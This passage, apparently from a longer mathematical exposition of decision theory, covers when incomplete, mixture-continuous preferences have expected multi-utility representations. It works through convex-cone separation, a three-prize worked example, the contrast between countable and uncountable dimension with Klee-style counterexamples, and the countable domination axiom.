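Every mixture-preserving function u on M extends to V as a linear functional L plus a constant. The constant cancels from differences, so u(x) − u(y) = L(x − y). A family U therefore represents ≽ exactly when C consists of the vectors v with L(v) ≥ 0 for the linear part L of every function in U. This makes C an intersection of weakly closed half-spaces, so C must be weakly closed for a representation to exist.

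Weak closure implies algebraic closure, because a linear functional that is nonnegative along a segment is also nonnegative at its endpoint. This restates geometrically the earlier proof that a multi-representation implies mixture continuity. The difficult question is whether a cone that contains the endpoints of all its segments must be an intersection of half-spaces.

### One utility function for each point outside the cone

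Suppose C is weakly closed and v is a vector outside it. The strong separating hyperplane theorem then gives a linear functional L and a number k such that L(v) < k and L(w) ≥ k for every w in C.

Because C is a cone, we can replace k by 0. If L(w) were negative for some w in C, then L(nw) = nL(w) would fall below k for large enough n, which is impossible because nw is also in C. So L is nonnegative on C. Since C contains 0 and L(0) = 0, k is at most 0, so L(v) < k ≤ 0.

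The vector v can be written as λ(x − y), and since it is outside C, x is not at least as good as y. The functional L is a utility function that is consistent with every ranking in ≽ but gives x a lower value than y. Collecting one such function for each vector outside C gives a multi-representation, in which x ≽ y exactly when every function gives x at least as high a value as y. When C is all of V, there are no vectors outside it, and a single constant function represents the universal indifference.

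This construction usually produces a far larger family than necessary. In the three-prize example, the family contains infinitely many functions, although two are enough.

In finite dimensions, the functional can be written explicitly. Let c be the point of C closest to v, and define L(w) as the inner product of c − v with w. If L(w) were negative for some w in C, a short step from c in the direction w would stay in C and end closer to v, which is impossible. Moving c either way along its own ray cannot reduce the distance either, so L(c) = 0. Therefore L(v) = −|c − v|², which is negative.

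### Complete preferences

If ≽ is complete, then for every vector v, v or −v is in C. If C is also algebraically closed and not all of V, then C is a half-space, and one utility function represents the preference. The proof works in any dimension and does not need the separating hyperplane theorem.

Let p be a strict improvement, meaning that p is in C and −p is not. We will measure every other change in units of p. For any vector w, let A be the set of real numbers t for which w − tp is in C, and let B be the set for which tp − w is in C. By completeness, every real number belongs to A or B (or both), and both sets are closed because C is algebraically closed.

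Neither set is empty. If w − tp were not in C for any t, then tp − w would be in C for every t. Setting t = −n and dividing by n would put −p − w/n in C for every n, so −p would be in C by algebraic closure, a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to the other set. As in Denti's proof, it follows that some t belongs to both sets. For that t, the change w is exactly as good as t copies of p.

Let L(w) be this number. It is unique, since otherwise p itself would be an indifferent change. L is linear because linear combinations of indifferent changes are indifferent, and w is in C exactly when L(w) ≥ 0. Restricting L to M gives the utility function of the classical theorem.

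### Finite dimension

In a finite-dimensional space, the weak topology is the Euclidean one, because every linear functional depends on finitely many coordinates. It remains to show that an algebraically closed convex cone C contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, not only the endpoints of its segments.

Let v₁, v₂, … be vectors in C that converge to v. If C contains only 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, choose as many linearly independent vectors w₁, …, w_d in C as possible, and let p be their sum. These d vectors span the same subspace as C, which also contains v. Any vector in the subspace close enough to p is a combination of w₁, …, w_d with positive coefficients, so it is in C. The same holds near εp for every ε > 0.

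Now write

v + εp = vₙ + (εp + v − vₙ).

For large n, the vector in brackets is very close to εp and is therefore in C. vₙ is also in C, so the sum is too. This holds for every ε > 0, so C contains the segment from v to v + p, except perhaps v itself. C is algebraically closed, so it also contains v.

In finite dimension, a multi-representation therefore requires no continuity condition beyond mixture continuity, whichever pairs of alternatives a person leaves unranked. This covers lotteries over finitely many prizes, and acts that assign such lotteries to finitely many states.

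Shapley and Baucells obtained the finite-dimensional result from a condition they called properness, which requires the cone to have a point such as p in its relative interior. A version they published in 2008 also required M itself to be closed. McCarthy and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2017. It is unnecessary because the proof above concerns only the cone. For example, the set M of chances strictly between 0 and 1 is not closed, but "a higher chance is better" still has the closed half-line as its cone.

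In infinite dimensions, such a p may not exist, because the subspace spanned by C may have no finite spanning set. The two kinds of closure can then differ.

### The three prizes in reverse

The opening example began with two utility functions and derived a ranking from them. In practice one is more likely to begin with a few comparisons and look for the utilities. Suppose that someone states only that

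m ≽ 0.3g + 0.7b and 0.7g + 0.3b ≽ m.

They have not even said that g is better than b. Let ℓ be the change that gives m its lower limit and h the change that gives it its upper limit:

ℓ = m − (0.3g + 0.7b) = (−0.7, 1, −0.3)

h = (0.7g + 0.3b) − m = (0.3, −1, 0.7)

The smallest convex cone that contains both ℓ and h consists of all vectors aℓ + ch with a ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0. It is a wedge in the plane V, with edges along ℓ and h.

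To find the utilities, take any change v with entries v_b, v_m and v_g, and solve v = aℓ + ch for the coefficients. The entries for m and g give two equations, a − c = v_m and −0.3a + 0.7c = v_g. Their solution is

a = (0.7v_m + v_g)/0.4

c = (0.3v_m + v_g)/0.4

The vector v is in the cone exactly when neither coefficient is negative. The numerator of a is the change in expected utility when b, m and g have utilities (0, 0.7, 1). The numerator of c is the change when the utilities are (0, 0.3, 1). These are the two utility functions from the opening example.

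Each function is zero along one side, or facet, of the cone and positive on the rest. The function (0, 0.3, 1) is zero along ℓ because it gives m the same utility as the gamble with a 0.3 chance of g, and (0, 0.7, 1) is zero along h. More generally, McCarthy and colleagues note that when the family is finite and the cone spans V, the smallest family has one function per facet.

The two statements also imply a preference for g over b, because ℓ + h = 0.4(g − b). Someone who ranks m above a gamble with a 0.3 chance of g and below one with a 0.7 chance has implicitly ranked the higher chance of g above the lower one.

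#### Testing a new comparison

Do the two statements imply that a gamble with a 0.8 chance of g is at least as good as m? The difference is

0.8g + 0.2b − m = (0.2, −1, 0.8) = 0.25ℓ + 1.25h.

Both coefficients are positive, so the comparison follows. It can also be derived directly from the axioms. We mix m ≽ 0.3g + 0.7b, with weight ⅙, and 0.7g + 0.3b ≽ m, with weight ⅚, then cancel everything that appears on both sides. This leaves a ⁸⁄₁₅ chance of g and a ²⁄₁₅ chance of b on the left, and a ⅔ chance of m on the right. Rescaling each side so its probabilities sum to 1 gives 0.8g + 0.2b ≽ m.

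For the even gamble the result is different:

0.5g + 0.5b − m = (0.5, −1, 0.5) = −0.5ℓ + 0.5h.

The coefficient of ℓ is negative, and no other coefficients are possible because ℓ and h are linearly independent. Reversing the comparison reverses both signs, so the coefficient of h becomes negative. The statements therefore imply neither ranking.

The nearest-point construction gives a utility function that ranks m above the even gamble. The point of the wedge closest to (0.5, −1, 0.5) is about 0.949h. Subtracting (0.5, −1, 0.5) from that point gives roughly (−0.215, 0.051, 0.165). Shifting and rescaling the result so that b has utility 0 and g has utility 1 gives (0, 0.7, 1), so the utility of m is 0.2 higher than that of the even gamble.

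With more prizes and comparisons, one can use linear programming. Let r₁ to r_k be the differences that correspond to the stated comparisons, and let v be the difference to be tested. By Farkas' lemma, exactly one of two things is true:

- There are coefficients a₁, …, a_k ≥ 0 with v = a₁r₁ + … + a_kr_k.
- There is a utility function u under which none of the changes r₁ to r_k lowers expected utility, but v does.

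The coefficients show how to derive the new comparison from the old ones, and the utility function gives a counterexample. A linear program finds whichever exists. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) also connects linear programming with the finite case, where the cone has flat sides and the utilities form a polyhedron. The test does not require listing all the facets, whose number can grow very quickly with the number of prizes and comparisons.

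#### Adding and correcting statements

Each new statement either enlarges the cone or leaves it unchanged, and a larger cone is compatible with fewer utility functions. If the person adds m ≽ 0.6g + 0.4b, the lower limit on m's utility rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and (0, 0.6, 1) replaces (0, 0.3, 1).

If the limits meet at 0.5, the person is indifferent between m and the even gamble. The vectors ℓ and h are then opposites, so their sum is 0 and no longer implies that g is better than b. The cone is only a line, so representing the relation requires both (0, 0.5, 1) and its negative (0, −0.5, −1). The person has to state separately that g ≽ b, which turns the line into a half-plane and leaves (0, 0.5, 1) as the only utility function needed.

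If the limits cross, so that m is at least as good as a 0.7 chance of g but no better than a 0.3 chance, then b ≽ g. Adding g ≽ b makes the cone the whole plane, and all lotteries become indifferent. *The shape of incomplete preferences* rules this out with an axiom that the best prize is strictly better than the worst. In an interview, a cone that fills the whole space is a sign that the person has made a mistake or that their preferences violate independence.

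Strict preferences need a separate check. If r is in the cone, the change it represents is at least neutral, but the preference is strict only if −r is not in the cone. If someone states a strict preference and their other comparisons imply the reverse, the statements conflict even when the cone is not the whole space.

The smallest cone contains only what the statements imply, so it leaves m and the even gamble unranked. The person may really have no ranking of the two, or may have one that nobody has asked about. *The shape of incomplete preferences* mentions both partial information and limited powers of discrimination as reasons for dropping completeness, and the mathematics is the same for both. But asking the person to compare the two options would produce a ranking only if they already have one.

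### When a finite family is enough

Finitely many comparisons over finitely many outcomes always give a finite family of utilities. The proof uses the same idea as the three-prize calculation. A vector v is in the cone when v = a₁r₁ + … + a_kr_k for some nonnegative coefficients a₁ to a_k. This condition is a finite list of linear equations and inequalities in v and the coefficients, and we can eliminate the coefficients one at a time.

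If an equation contains a₁, we solve it for a₁ and substitute the result into the other conditions. Otherwise, each inequality that contains a₁ sets either a lower or an upper limit on it. A suitable value of a₁ exists exactly when every lower limit is at most every upper limit, which is again a finite list of linear inequalities. After k rounds, only conditions on v remain. Writing each equation as two inequalities puts them all in the form L(v) ≥ 0, and the corresponding functions form the family. The same calculation shows that the cone is closed, so a finite list of weak comparisons never violates mixture continuity.

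*The shape of incomplete preferences* reaches a similar conclusion for acts with finitely many states and outcomes. It assumes a best and a worst outcome and normalises the utility functions accordingly. When finitely many comparisons generate the preference, the set of all normalised functions that respect them is a convex polytope, a bounded region with finitely many corners. With three prizes and one state, the axioms by themselves allow the third prize, m, to have any utility between those of the worst and best outcomes, 0 and 1. The two stated comparisons narrow this range to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the utility functions at the two endpoints are enough to represent the preference.

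An infinite list of comparisons can produce a cone that isn't closed. If, for every p below 0.3, the person says that m is at least as good as the gamble with chance p of g, but says nothing about p = 0.3, the resulting cone lacks the edge along ℓ. Its closure includes that edge, so mixture continuity adds the comparison at p = 0.3, which no finite number of the statements implies.

With three prizes, a finite family is enough even for an infinite list, once we close the cone. A closed convex cone in a plane is the origin, a ray, a line, a wedge, a half-plane or the whole plane, and each needs at most three utility functions. With four prizes, V has three dimensions and the cone can be round, like an ice-cream cone extended without end. Such a cone is closed, so the preference has a multi-representation, but it needs infinitely many utility functions because an intersection of finitely many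 half-spaces has flat sides.

Finite families are much more restrictive when there are infinitely many prizes. A family of n functions assigns n numbers to each lottery, and lotteries with the same numbers are indifferent. McCarthy and colleagues show that the space of lotteries therefore has at most n dimensions once we treat indifferent lotteries as identical. For example, no finite family represents first-order stochastic dominance over arbitrarily fine amounts of money up to $100, because no two different lotteries are indifferent under dominance and the lotteries span infinitely many dimensions.

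In *Finite expected multi-utility representation*, Borie (2020) shows that, for a compact metric space of prizes, such as all sums from $0 to $100, adding one axiom to the standard axioms of expected utility is necessary and sufficient for a finite family of utility functions to represent the preferences. When the space of prizes is infinite, any such condition implies a great deal of indifference. For example, two utility functions can represent the preferences of a patient who judges treatments only by expected years of life and expected cost, but this patient is indifferent between a certain ten years and an even chance of five or fifteen at the same cost.

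## Why countable dimension is enough and uncountable dimension is not

In finite dimension, strong independence and mixture continuity guarantee a multi-representation. McCarthy and colleagues showed that this result extends to countable dimension but not to uncountable dimension. A set is countable if it is finite or if one can list all its elements as a first, a second, a third and so on. The whole numbers are countable, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not.

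Call a preorder on a mixture space a mixture preorder if it satisfies strong independence. The two theorems are:

- **Countable dimension:** every mixture preorder that satisfies mixture continuity has a multi-representation.
- **Uncountable dimension:** every such mixture space has at least one mixture preorder that satisfies mixture continuity but has no multi-representation.

In uncountable dimension, the two axioms no longer guarantee a multi-representation, though many preferences still have one. Universal indifference has one in any dimension, and so does first-order stochastic dominance.

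Countable dimension helps only with mixture continuity. Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, gave a countable-dimensional example that satisfies Aumann's weaker continuity condition but lacks even the single utility function Aumann sought.

### Which spaces have countable dimension

One can find the dimension of a mixture space without using vectors. It is one less than the largest number of options such that no mixture of some of them equals a mixture of others. With n prizes, the n sure prizes form a largest such set, so the dimension is n − 1, as found earlier.

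The set of simple lotteries over countably many prizes has countable dimension, because each lottery is a mixture of finitely many sure prizes. For example, the dimension is countable when prizes are sums of money in whole cents, even with no upper limit. It is also countable for the set of acts that assign such a lottery to each of finitely many states. If a prize can be any real number of dollars, the dimension is uncountable, because there are uncountably many sure prizes and none is a mixture of the others.

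Countably many prizes are not enough if a lottery can give positive probability to infinitely many of them. If the prizes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then for each r between 0 and 1 there is a lottery G_r that gives prize k with probability (1−r)r^(k−1). One could run G_r by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability r until it lands tails, then giving the prize whose number equals the number of tosses.

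These lotteries are linearly independent. Suppose that some combination of finitely many of them, with nonzero coefficients, gave every prize a total of 0. Let r be the largest index among them. If we divide the total for prize k by r^(k−1), every term except the one from G_r tends to 0 as k grows, so the coefficient of G_r must be 0, which contradicts the assumption. There is a G_r for every real number r between 0 and 1, so the dimension is uncountable.

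The same is true of the Borel lotteries on an infinite compact metric space, such as the interval from $0 to $100. Economists usually work with these lotteries, which include continuous distributions such as the uniform distribution. Any infinite space of prizes contains an infinite list of distinct prizes, and hence a copy of every G_r.

### The proof for countable dimension

Let C be the positive cone of a mixture preorder that satisfies mixture continuity, so C is algebraically closed. As before, for each vector v outside C, we need a linear functional L that is nonnegative on C and negative at v.

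For every finite-dimensional subspace W of V, the slice C ∩ W is an algebraically closed convex cone in W, so it is closed in the Euclidean topology by the finite-dimensional result. This holds whatever the dimension of V.

In the finite topology, a set is closed exactly when all its finite-dimensional slices are closed. C is closed in this topology. To separate v from C, we also need the topology to be locally convex, meaning that every open set contains a convex open set around each of its points. Victor Klee showed in *Convex sets in linear spaces. III* (1953) that the finite topology is locally convex when the dimension is countable, and McCarthy and colleagues use this result.

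For the cone C, we can build the convex set directly. Let b₁, b₂, b₃, … be a basis of V, and start with the set U₀ that contains only v. At step n, thicken the previous set in the direction of bₙ:

Uₙ = {u + tbₙ : u in Uₙ₋₁ and −εₙ ≤ t ≤ εₙ}.

We have to choose εₙ > 0 so that Uₙ still does not meet C, which is always possible. The set Uₙ₋₁ is closed and bounded and lies in a finite-dimensional space, where the slice of C is also closed. Since the two sets do not meet, the distance between them is positive, and a small enough εₙ keeps Uₙ at a positive distance from the slice.

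Let U be the union of all these sets. It is convex and does not meet C. It also contains a short segment from v in every direction, because each direction is a combination of finitely many basis vectors and U has positive width along each of them.

The convex sets U and C do not meet, and U extends at least a little way from v in every direction. The separation theorem for convex sets therefore gives a nonzero linear functional L and a number k with L(u) ≤ k for every u in U and L(w) ≥ k for every w in C. Since U extends from v in a direction that increases L, L(v) < k. Since C is a cone, L is nonnegative on C and k ≤ 0, as before. Hence L(v) < 0, which completes the proof.

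The proof builds all of U before choosing L. If it instead defined L on one finite-dimensional subspace and extended it one dimension at a time, an early choice could make a later extension impossible. For example, suppose a plane touches a round cone in three dimensions along a single ray. A functional on the plane that is zero along this ray and negative at v is nonnegative on the part of the cone that lies in the plane. But any functional that is nonnegative on the whole cone and zero along the ray must be zero on the entire plane, so the first functional has no extension that is nonnegative on the cone.

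The same question arises outside decision theory. In *Closures of quadratic modules*, Cimprič, Marshall and Netzer (2009) study cones in the space of polynomials, which has countable dimension because the monomials form a countable basis. They too use the fact that, in countable dimension, a set is closed if its intersection with every finite-dimensional subspace is closed.

### A preference with no multi-representation

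For uncountable dimension, McCarthy and colleagues construct a cone by modifying a convex set of Klee's. When the options are simple lotteries, the cone corresponds to a short list of comparisons. Let the prizes be the status quo o, a prize s, and one ticket for every real number between 0 and 1. The person makes the following comparison for every nonempty finite set A of tickets:

If A has n tickets, a lottery that gives s with probability n/(n+1) and a ticket drawn at random from A with probability 1/(n+1) is at least as good as o.

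With one ticket, for example, the person accepts an even chance of s or the ticket in exchange for o. With 99 tickets, they accept a 99% chance of s and a 1% chance of a random ticket. Their only other comparisons are those that follow from these by strong independence and transitivity.

To turn the list into a cone, take o as the origin. Let b₀ = s − o and, for each ticket t, let b_t = t − o. These vectors form an uncountable basis of V. For a set A of n tickets, let

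y_A = (1/n²) × the sum of b_t over all t in A.

The difference between the lottery in the list and o is then n/(n+1) times (y_A + b₀). The positive cone K is the smallest convex cone that contains y_A + b₀ for every nonempty finite set A.

Every vector in K except 0 has a positive coefficient on at least one ticket. Neither b₀ nor −b₀ has a positive coefficient on any ticket, so neither is in K, and the person does not rank s and o.

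#### Why the preference is mixture continuous

We need to show that K is algebraically closed. Take a line segment that lies in K except perhaps for its endpoint v. Let A be the set of tickets involved in the vectors at its two ends. A is finite, and every vector on the segment involves only tickets in A.

A vector in K is a positive combination of vectors y_B + b₀, where each B is a finite set of tickets. No ticket has a negative coefficient in any of these vectors, so tickets cannot cancel. A vector in K that involves only tickets in A must therefore be a combination of those y_B + b₀ for which B is a subset of A. There are finitely many such subsets, and a cone generated by finitely many vectors is closed. The cone generated by these vectors therefore contains v, and so does K.

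A lottery over s and n given tickets ranks above o only if its chance of s is at most n/(n+1). Suppose we mix s with a fixed lottery x and let the share of x shrink to zero. Since x involves only finitely many tickets, the chance of s eventually exceeds this limit, and the mixture no longer ranks above o. Mixture continuity would require s ≽ o only if all these mixtures ranked above o, which is not the case for any x.

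#### Why no utility function ranks o above s

Suppose that a mixture-preserving function u respects all the comparisons and gives o a higher value than s. We can shift and rescale it so that u(o) = 0 and u(s) = −1. The comparison for a set A of n tickets then becomes

(1/(n+1)) × (average utility of the tickets in A) ≥ n/(n+1),

so the average utility of any n tickets must be at least n.

So only finitely many tickets can have utilities below any given whole number N. If n tickets all have utilities below N, their average is also below N, so n must be less than N. Every ticket has a utility below some whole number, so we could list all the tickets by going through N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the tickets correspond to the real numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot be listed. Therefore no such function u exists, and every mixture-preserving function that respects the comparisons gives s at least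 the value of o.

Because s ≽ o is false, any multi-representation would have to include a function that ranks o above s. The preference therefore has no multi-representation, even though it satisfies both axioms.

The same construction works in every mixture space of uncountable dimension. We take any uncountable basis of V, choose one element as b₀, and let the others replace the b_t. The resulting cone defines a mixture preorder on the space. McCarthy and colleagues describe the geometry in an earlier version. If we cut K at the level where the coefficient of b₀ is 1 and subtract b₀, we get Klee's original set, which consists of all mixtures of the vectors y_A. This set is algebraically closed and does not contain 0, yet no linear functional strictly separates 0 from it.

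#### The same comparisons with countably many tickets

If the tickets form a list t₁, t₂, t₃, …, a suitable utility function is easy to find. Let f be the linear functional with

f(b₀) = −1 and f(b_k) = 2k,

where b_k = t_k − o. Among all sets of n tickets, the first n have the lowest total value, 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n+1). For any set A of n tickets, we therefore have

f(y_A + b₀) ≥ n(n+1)/n² − 1 = 1/n > 0.

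So f satisfies every comparison on the list and still ranks o above s. Someone with this utility function regards s as a small loss and accepts the lotteries because of the tickets. They accept a 99% chance of s because the average value of any 99 tickets is at least 100.

With countably many tickets, we can give each new ticket a higher value than the last. These values have to increase without limit, so no bounded utility function would work even in this case. With uncountably many tickets, infinitely many must have values below some fixed whole number. The average value of a large enough set of these tickets is too low to make up for the loss from s.

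#### Where the earlier proof breaks down

The proof for countable dimension depended on building a convex set around v that does not meet the cone. This is impossible for v = b₀ and the cone K. Suppose U is a convex set with room around b₀ in every direction, so that for each ticket t it contains b₀ + εb_t for all sufficiently small ε > 0. How small ε must be can vary from ticket to ticket, but since there are uncountably many tickets, there is a whole number N such that, for infinitely many tickets, every positive ε ≤ 1/N works.

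Let A be a set of n of these tickets, with n at least N. Then U contains b₀ + (1/n)b_t for each t in A. Since U is convex, it also contains their average, which is b₀ + y_A. This vector is in K, so U meets K.

K is therefore not closed in any locally convex topology, although all its finite-dimensional slices are closed. So the finite topology cannot be locally convex in uncountable dimension. Klee (1962), in *Exotic topologies for linear spaces*, reports that the finest topology in which the vector operations are continuous is also not locally convex in uncountable dimension, even though it is locally convex on every subspace of countably infinite dimension.

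K also has no relative algebraic interior, meaning that it contains no point from which one can move a short way in every direction within its span without leaving K. Mohammadi and Soleimani-damaneh (2017) prove in *Reconstruction of the core convex topology and its applications in vector optimization* that an algebraically closed convex set with such a point is closed in the strongest locally convex topology, whatever the dimension. K therefore cannot have one. We can also check this directly. Any vector in K has coefficient zero on some ticket t, so subtracting any positive multiple of b_t + b₀ makes that coefficient negative and takes the vector out of K.

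### An unranked pair without a witness

In the ticket example, the person leaves s and o unranked. Some utility functions that respect the person's comparisons rank s above o, such as the one that gives s the value 1 and everything else 0, but none ranks o above s.

If we use all the functions that respect the comparisons, the relation they represent therefore ranks s strictly above o. This is the smallest relation with a multi-representation that includes everything the person has said, and it is simpler than the original. It follows from the comparisons that s is at least as good as o and that, for each ticket, an even chance of s or that ticket is at least as good as o. The other lotteries in the list are mixtures of these. The lottery for a set A of n tickets gives weight (n−1)/(n+1) to s and weight 2/(n+1) to an even chance of s or a random ticket from A. The relation is represented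 by one utility function for each ticket, which gives the probability of that ticket, and one further function, which gives the probability of s minus the total probability of all the tickets.

K already satisfies mixture continuity, so adding the comparisons that mixture continuity requires would not produce this relation. Adding limits of sequences would not produce it either. Cimprič and colleagues show that a vector v is the limit of a sequence in a cone exactly when there is a vector q such that v + εq is in the cone for every ε > 0. An algebraically closed cone such as K already contains every such v, so b₀, which lies outside K, is not the limit of a sequence in K. They also describe cones for which one has to add the limits of sequences exactly n times to reach the closure, but adding these limits to K changes nothing.

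The lotteries in the list do not converge to s in the weak topology, even though their chances of s (½, ⅔, ¾ and so on) tend to 1. Convergence in this topology requires expected utilities to converge under every utility function, including unbounded ones. If each lottery includes a new ticket, some utility function gives the new tickets values that grow fast enough to offset their shrinking probabilities. A continuity condition based on the probabilities alone would force the person to rank s at least as high as o.

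Whether the person should accept the ranking s ≽ o depends on why they left s and o unranked. With countably many tickets, they can say that s may be a loss and that some of the tickets may be extremely valuable. With uncountably many, they cannot say this, because no assignment of values that fits all the comparisons makes s a loss. Someone who thinks that gaps in preferences must come from uncertainty or conflict about values has a reason to require s ≽ o, and so to adopt an axiom stronger than mixture continuity. Those who think rationality requires nothing beyond the existing axioms have to accept that some gaps have no such explanation.

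No countable record of choices, finite or infinite, could reveal the problem. Any such record involves only countably many tickets, and on lotteries over those tickets, o and s, the preference has a multi-representation. For each such set of tickets, some utility function ranks o above s, but any extension of that function to all the tickets violates some other comparison in the list.

The example therefore matters little for eliciting preferences in an interview, but it matters for general theorems about lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had proved a representation theorem for Borel lotteries on compact metric spaces by assuming a stronger form of continuity, and they asked whether mixture continuity would be enough. They knew it was enough for finitely many prizes. McCarthy and colleagues point out that, by their own theorem for uncountable dimension, mixture continuity is not enough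 whenever the space is infinite.

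## A test for large spaces: countable domination

Mixture continuity is not enough for a multi-representation in uncountable dimension, and a stronger continuity condition may not help. For every uncountable set of prizes, *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* gives a preference over simple lotteries that respects the limits of all weakly convergent sequences but has no multi-representation. McCarthy and colleagues instead add a condition on the relative sizes of gains, which they call countable domination.

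### Comparing gains

If x ≽ y, call (x, y) a ranked pair, and think of it as the gain from having x instead of y. A ranked pair (x, y) weakly dominates another ranked pair (s, t) if

xαt ≽ yαs for some α strictly between 0 and 1.

Moving from the lottery on the right to the one on the left changes y to x with probability α and s to t with probability 1 − α. So (x, y) weakly dominates (s, t) when the person would risk the loss from s to t for a high enough chance of the gain from y to x.

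In terms of the positive cone C, the condition is that α(x − y) − (1−α)(s − t) is in C. Dividing by 1 − α shows that some positive multiple of x − y is at least as good as s − t. McCarthy and colleagues interpret this to mean that the difference in value between s and t is at most a finite multiple of the difference between x and y.

In the three-prize example, every gain has the form aℓ + ch with a and c nonnegative, and g − b = 2.5(ℓ + h). A large enough multiple of g − b has larger coefficients than any given gain, so (g, b) weakly dominates every ranked pair. But ℓ and h do not dominate each other, since nℓ − h has a negative coefficient however large n is. Under the utilities (0, 0.3, 1), ℓ is worth 0 and h is worth 0.4, while under (0, 0.7, 1) these values are reversed, so h is not infinitely more valuable than ℓ. Domination can therefore fail for incomplete preferences because the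 utility functions disagree, whereas for complete preferences it fails only if one gain is infinitely larger than the other, as in the lexicographic order.

Countable domination (CD) requires a countable set D of ranked pairs such that every ranked pair is weakly dominated by at least one pair in D. McCarthy and colleagues prove that any mixture preorder satisfying mixture continuity and CD has a multi-representation, whatever the dimension of the space.

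### Finding the countable set

The easiest case is a preference with a best option g and a worst option b. For any ranked pair (s, t), strong independence gives

g½t ≽ s½t ≽ s½b = b½s,

so (g, b) weakly dominates (s, t) with α = ½. The set D needs only this one pair. A preference with a best and a worst option therefore has a multi-representation whenever it is mixture continuous, even if the options span uncountably many dimensions.

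Suppose the options are simple lotteries whose prizes can be any nonnegative number of dollars, ranked by first-order stochastic dominance. There is no best option and the dimension is uncountable, but the pairs ($1, $0), ($2, $0), ($3, $0) and so on are enough for CD. Given any two simple lotteries, some whole number n exceeds all their prizes. Then $n for certain is at least as good as either lottery, and both lotteries are at least as good as $0, so the calculation for g and b applies. No single pair (x, y) is enough. If N is larger than every prize in x and y, then x gives no chance of winning $N or more, so no multiple of the gain from y to x can match the gain from $0 to $N.

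The ticket preference is mixture continuous but has no multi-representation, so it must violate CD. We can also show this directly. No vector in its cone K has a negative coefficient on a ticket, so a gain can dominate another only if it involves every ticket the other involves. Each gain involves finitely many tickets, so a countable set of gains involves only countably many. Some ticket t is therefore not involved in any gain in the set, and no gain in the set dominates the gain from o to an even chance of s or t.

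Adding a prize g that is at least as good as every ticket changes the example completely. The person accepts, in exchange for o, a lottery that gives s with probability n/(n+1) and otherwise a random ticket from a set of n. If we replace the ticket by g, the lottery is at least as good as before, so

g(1/(n+1))s ≽ o for every n.

The chance of g tends to 0 as n grows, so continuity requires s ≽ o, the ranking the original preference lacked. Without g, the person can keep moving to new tickets, and no fixed option bounds them all.

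### A family of three axioms

McCarthy and colleagues place CD in a family of axioms about domination, together with two stronger ones:

- **Archimedean axiom:** every strictly ranked pair weakly dominates every other strictly ranked pair.
- **Singleton domination:** some ranked pair weakly dominates every ranked pair.

The Archimedean axiom implies singleton domination, which implies CD. For mixture preorders, the Archimedean axiom is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, which requires that if x ≻ y ≻ z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y and another is worse.

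McCarthy and colleagues noted in 2017 that the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity together allow little incompleteness. Let p be a strict gain and w any gain. The set of numbers t ≥ 0 for which w − tp is in C is closed because C is algebraically closed. It is also bounded above, since otherwise w/n − p would be in C for every n, and so would −p. Let t be the largest number in the set. If w − tp were a strict gain, it would dominate p, and we could subtract a little more of p without leaving C. So w − tp is not a strict gain, and w is exactly as good as t copies of p.

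All gains are therefore on a single scale. The options fall into groups, with a complete ranking inside each group and no comparisons between groups. For example, someone might compare sums of money only when the chance of survival is the same. The three-prize preference does not have this structure, because m and the even gamble are both comparable with g but not with each other.

#### Gains for different people

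Coordinatewise comparison satisfies different axioms depending on the number of coordinates. Let S be a set of people. An option f assigns each person s a number f(s), their change in welfare, which is nonzero for only finitely many people. Let f ≽ g if f(s) ≥ g(s) for every s.

A gain weakly dominates another exactly when it benefits everyone whom the other benefits. Suppose there are three people and the second gain is (5, 0, 2). Write 1_A for the function that gives 1 to everyone in A and 0 to everyone else. The pair (1_{1,2,3}, 0) weakly dominates the gain if, for some α,

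α(1, 1, 1) ≥ (1−α)(5, 0, 2)

in every coordinate. The first coordinate is the most demanding. It requires α ≥ 5(1−α), so the condition holds once α ≥ 5/6. In the other direction there is no domination, because no multiple of (5, 0, 2) gives the second person anything.

The Archimedean axiom holds with one person, because any strict gain dominates any other, but fails with two, because a gain for one does not dominate a gain for the other. Singleton domination holds for any finite set S of people, because 1_S benefits everyone, but fails for infinite S, because each option affects only finitely many people. If S is countable, it has countably many finite subsets A, and the pairs (1_A, 0) satisfy CD. If S is uncountable, any countable set of gains leaves someone without a gain, so CD fails.

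The preference has a multi-representation in all these cases, with one function for each person. CD is therefore not necessary.

#### One dominating gain in any dimension

Singleton domination does not limit the dimension. Let W be a vector space with a norm, which assigns a length |v| to each vector v. The options are pairs (v, a), where v is in W and a is a real number, and

(v, a) ≽ (w, b) if and only if |v − w| ≤ a − b.

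If v is where someone lives and a is how much money they have, they agree to move when they gain at least one unit of money per unit of distance.

A gain has the form (d, e) with |d| ≤ e. Subtracting it from 2e units of money gives (−d, e), which is also in the cone. So the pair of (0, 1) and (0, 0), a gain of one unit of money without moving, weakly dominates every ranked pair. The Archimedean axiom fails if W contains a nonzero vector d, because the gain (d, |d|) includes exactly enough money for the move d. Taking away any money would make it unacceptable, so it does not dominate a gain of money alone.

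The functions a + φ(v), where φ is linear and |φ(v)| ≤ |v| for all v, form a multi-representation. Each describes a person who finds some directions better than others but never values a move at more than its length. W can have any dimension, and the extra dimensions matter to the preference because the person is never indifferent between two different options, and for any two options, some option is better than both. Adding features that the person ignores or refuses to trade would be an easier way to raise the dimension, but a less informative one.

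McCarthy and colleagues prove that CD holds in every space of countable dimension. More generally, it holds exactly when the span of C has a countable-dimensional subspace that contains, for each vector in the span, a vector at least as good. In the example of moving for money, the money axis is such a subspace, so one dimension is enough. McCarthy and colleagues also construct a preference that violates CD even though the options above any given option, and those below it, have only finite dimension.

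### Classes of gains and faces of the cone

Two ranked pairs are in the same Archimedean class if each weakly dominates the other. The three-prize example has four classes: indifferent pairs, gains along ℓ, gains along h, and gains that combine ℓ and h. These classes correspond to the tip of the wedge, its two edges and the whole wedge.

This correspondence holds for every mixture preorder. A face of C is a convex cone F inside C such that if the sum of two vectors in C is in F, both vectors are in F. For any v in C, the smallest face containing v, written Φ(v), is exactly the set of gains that v dominates.

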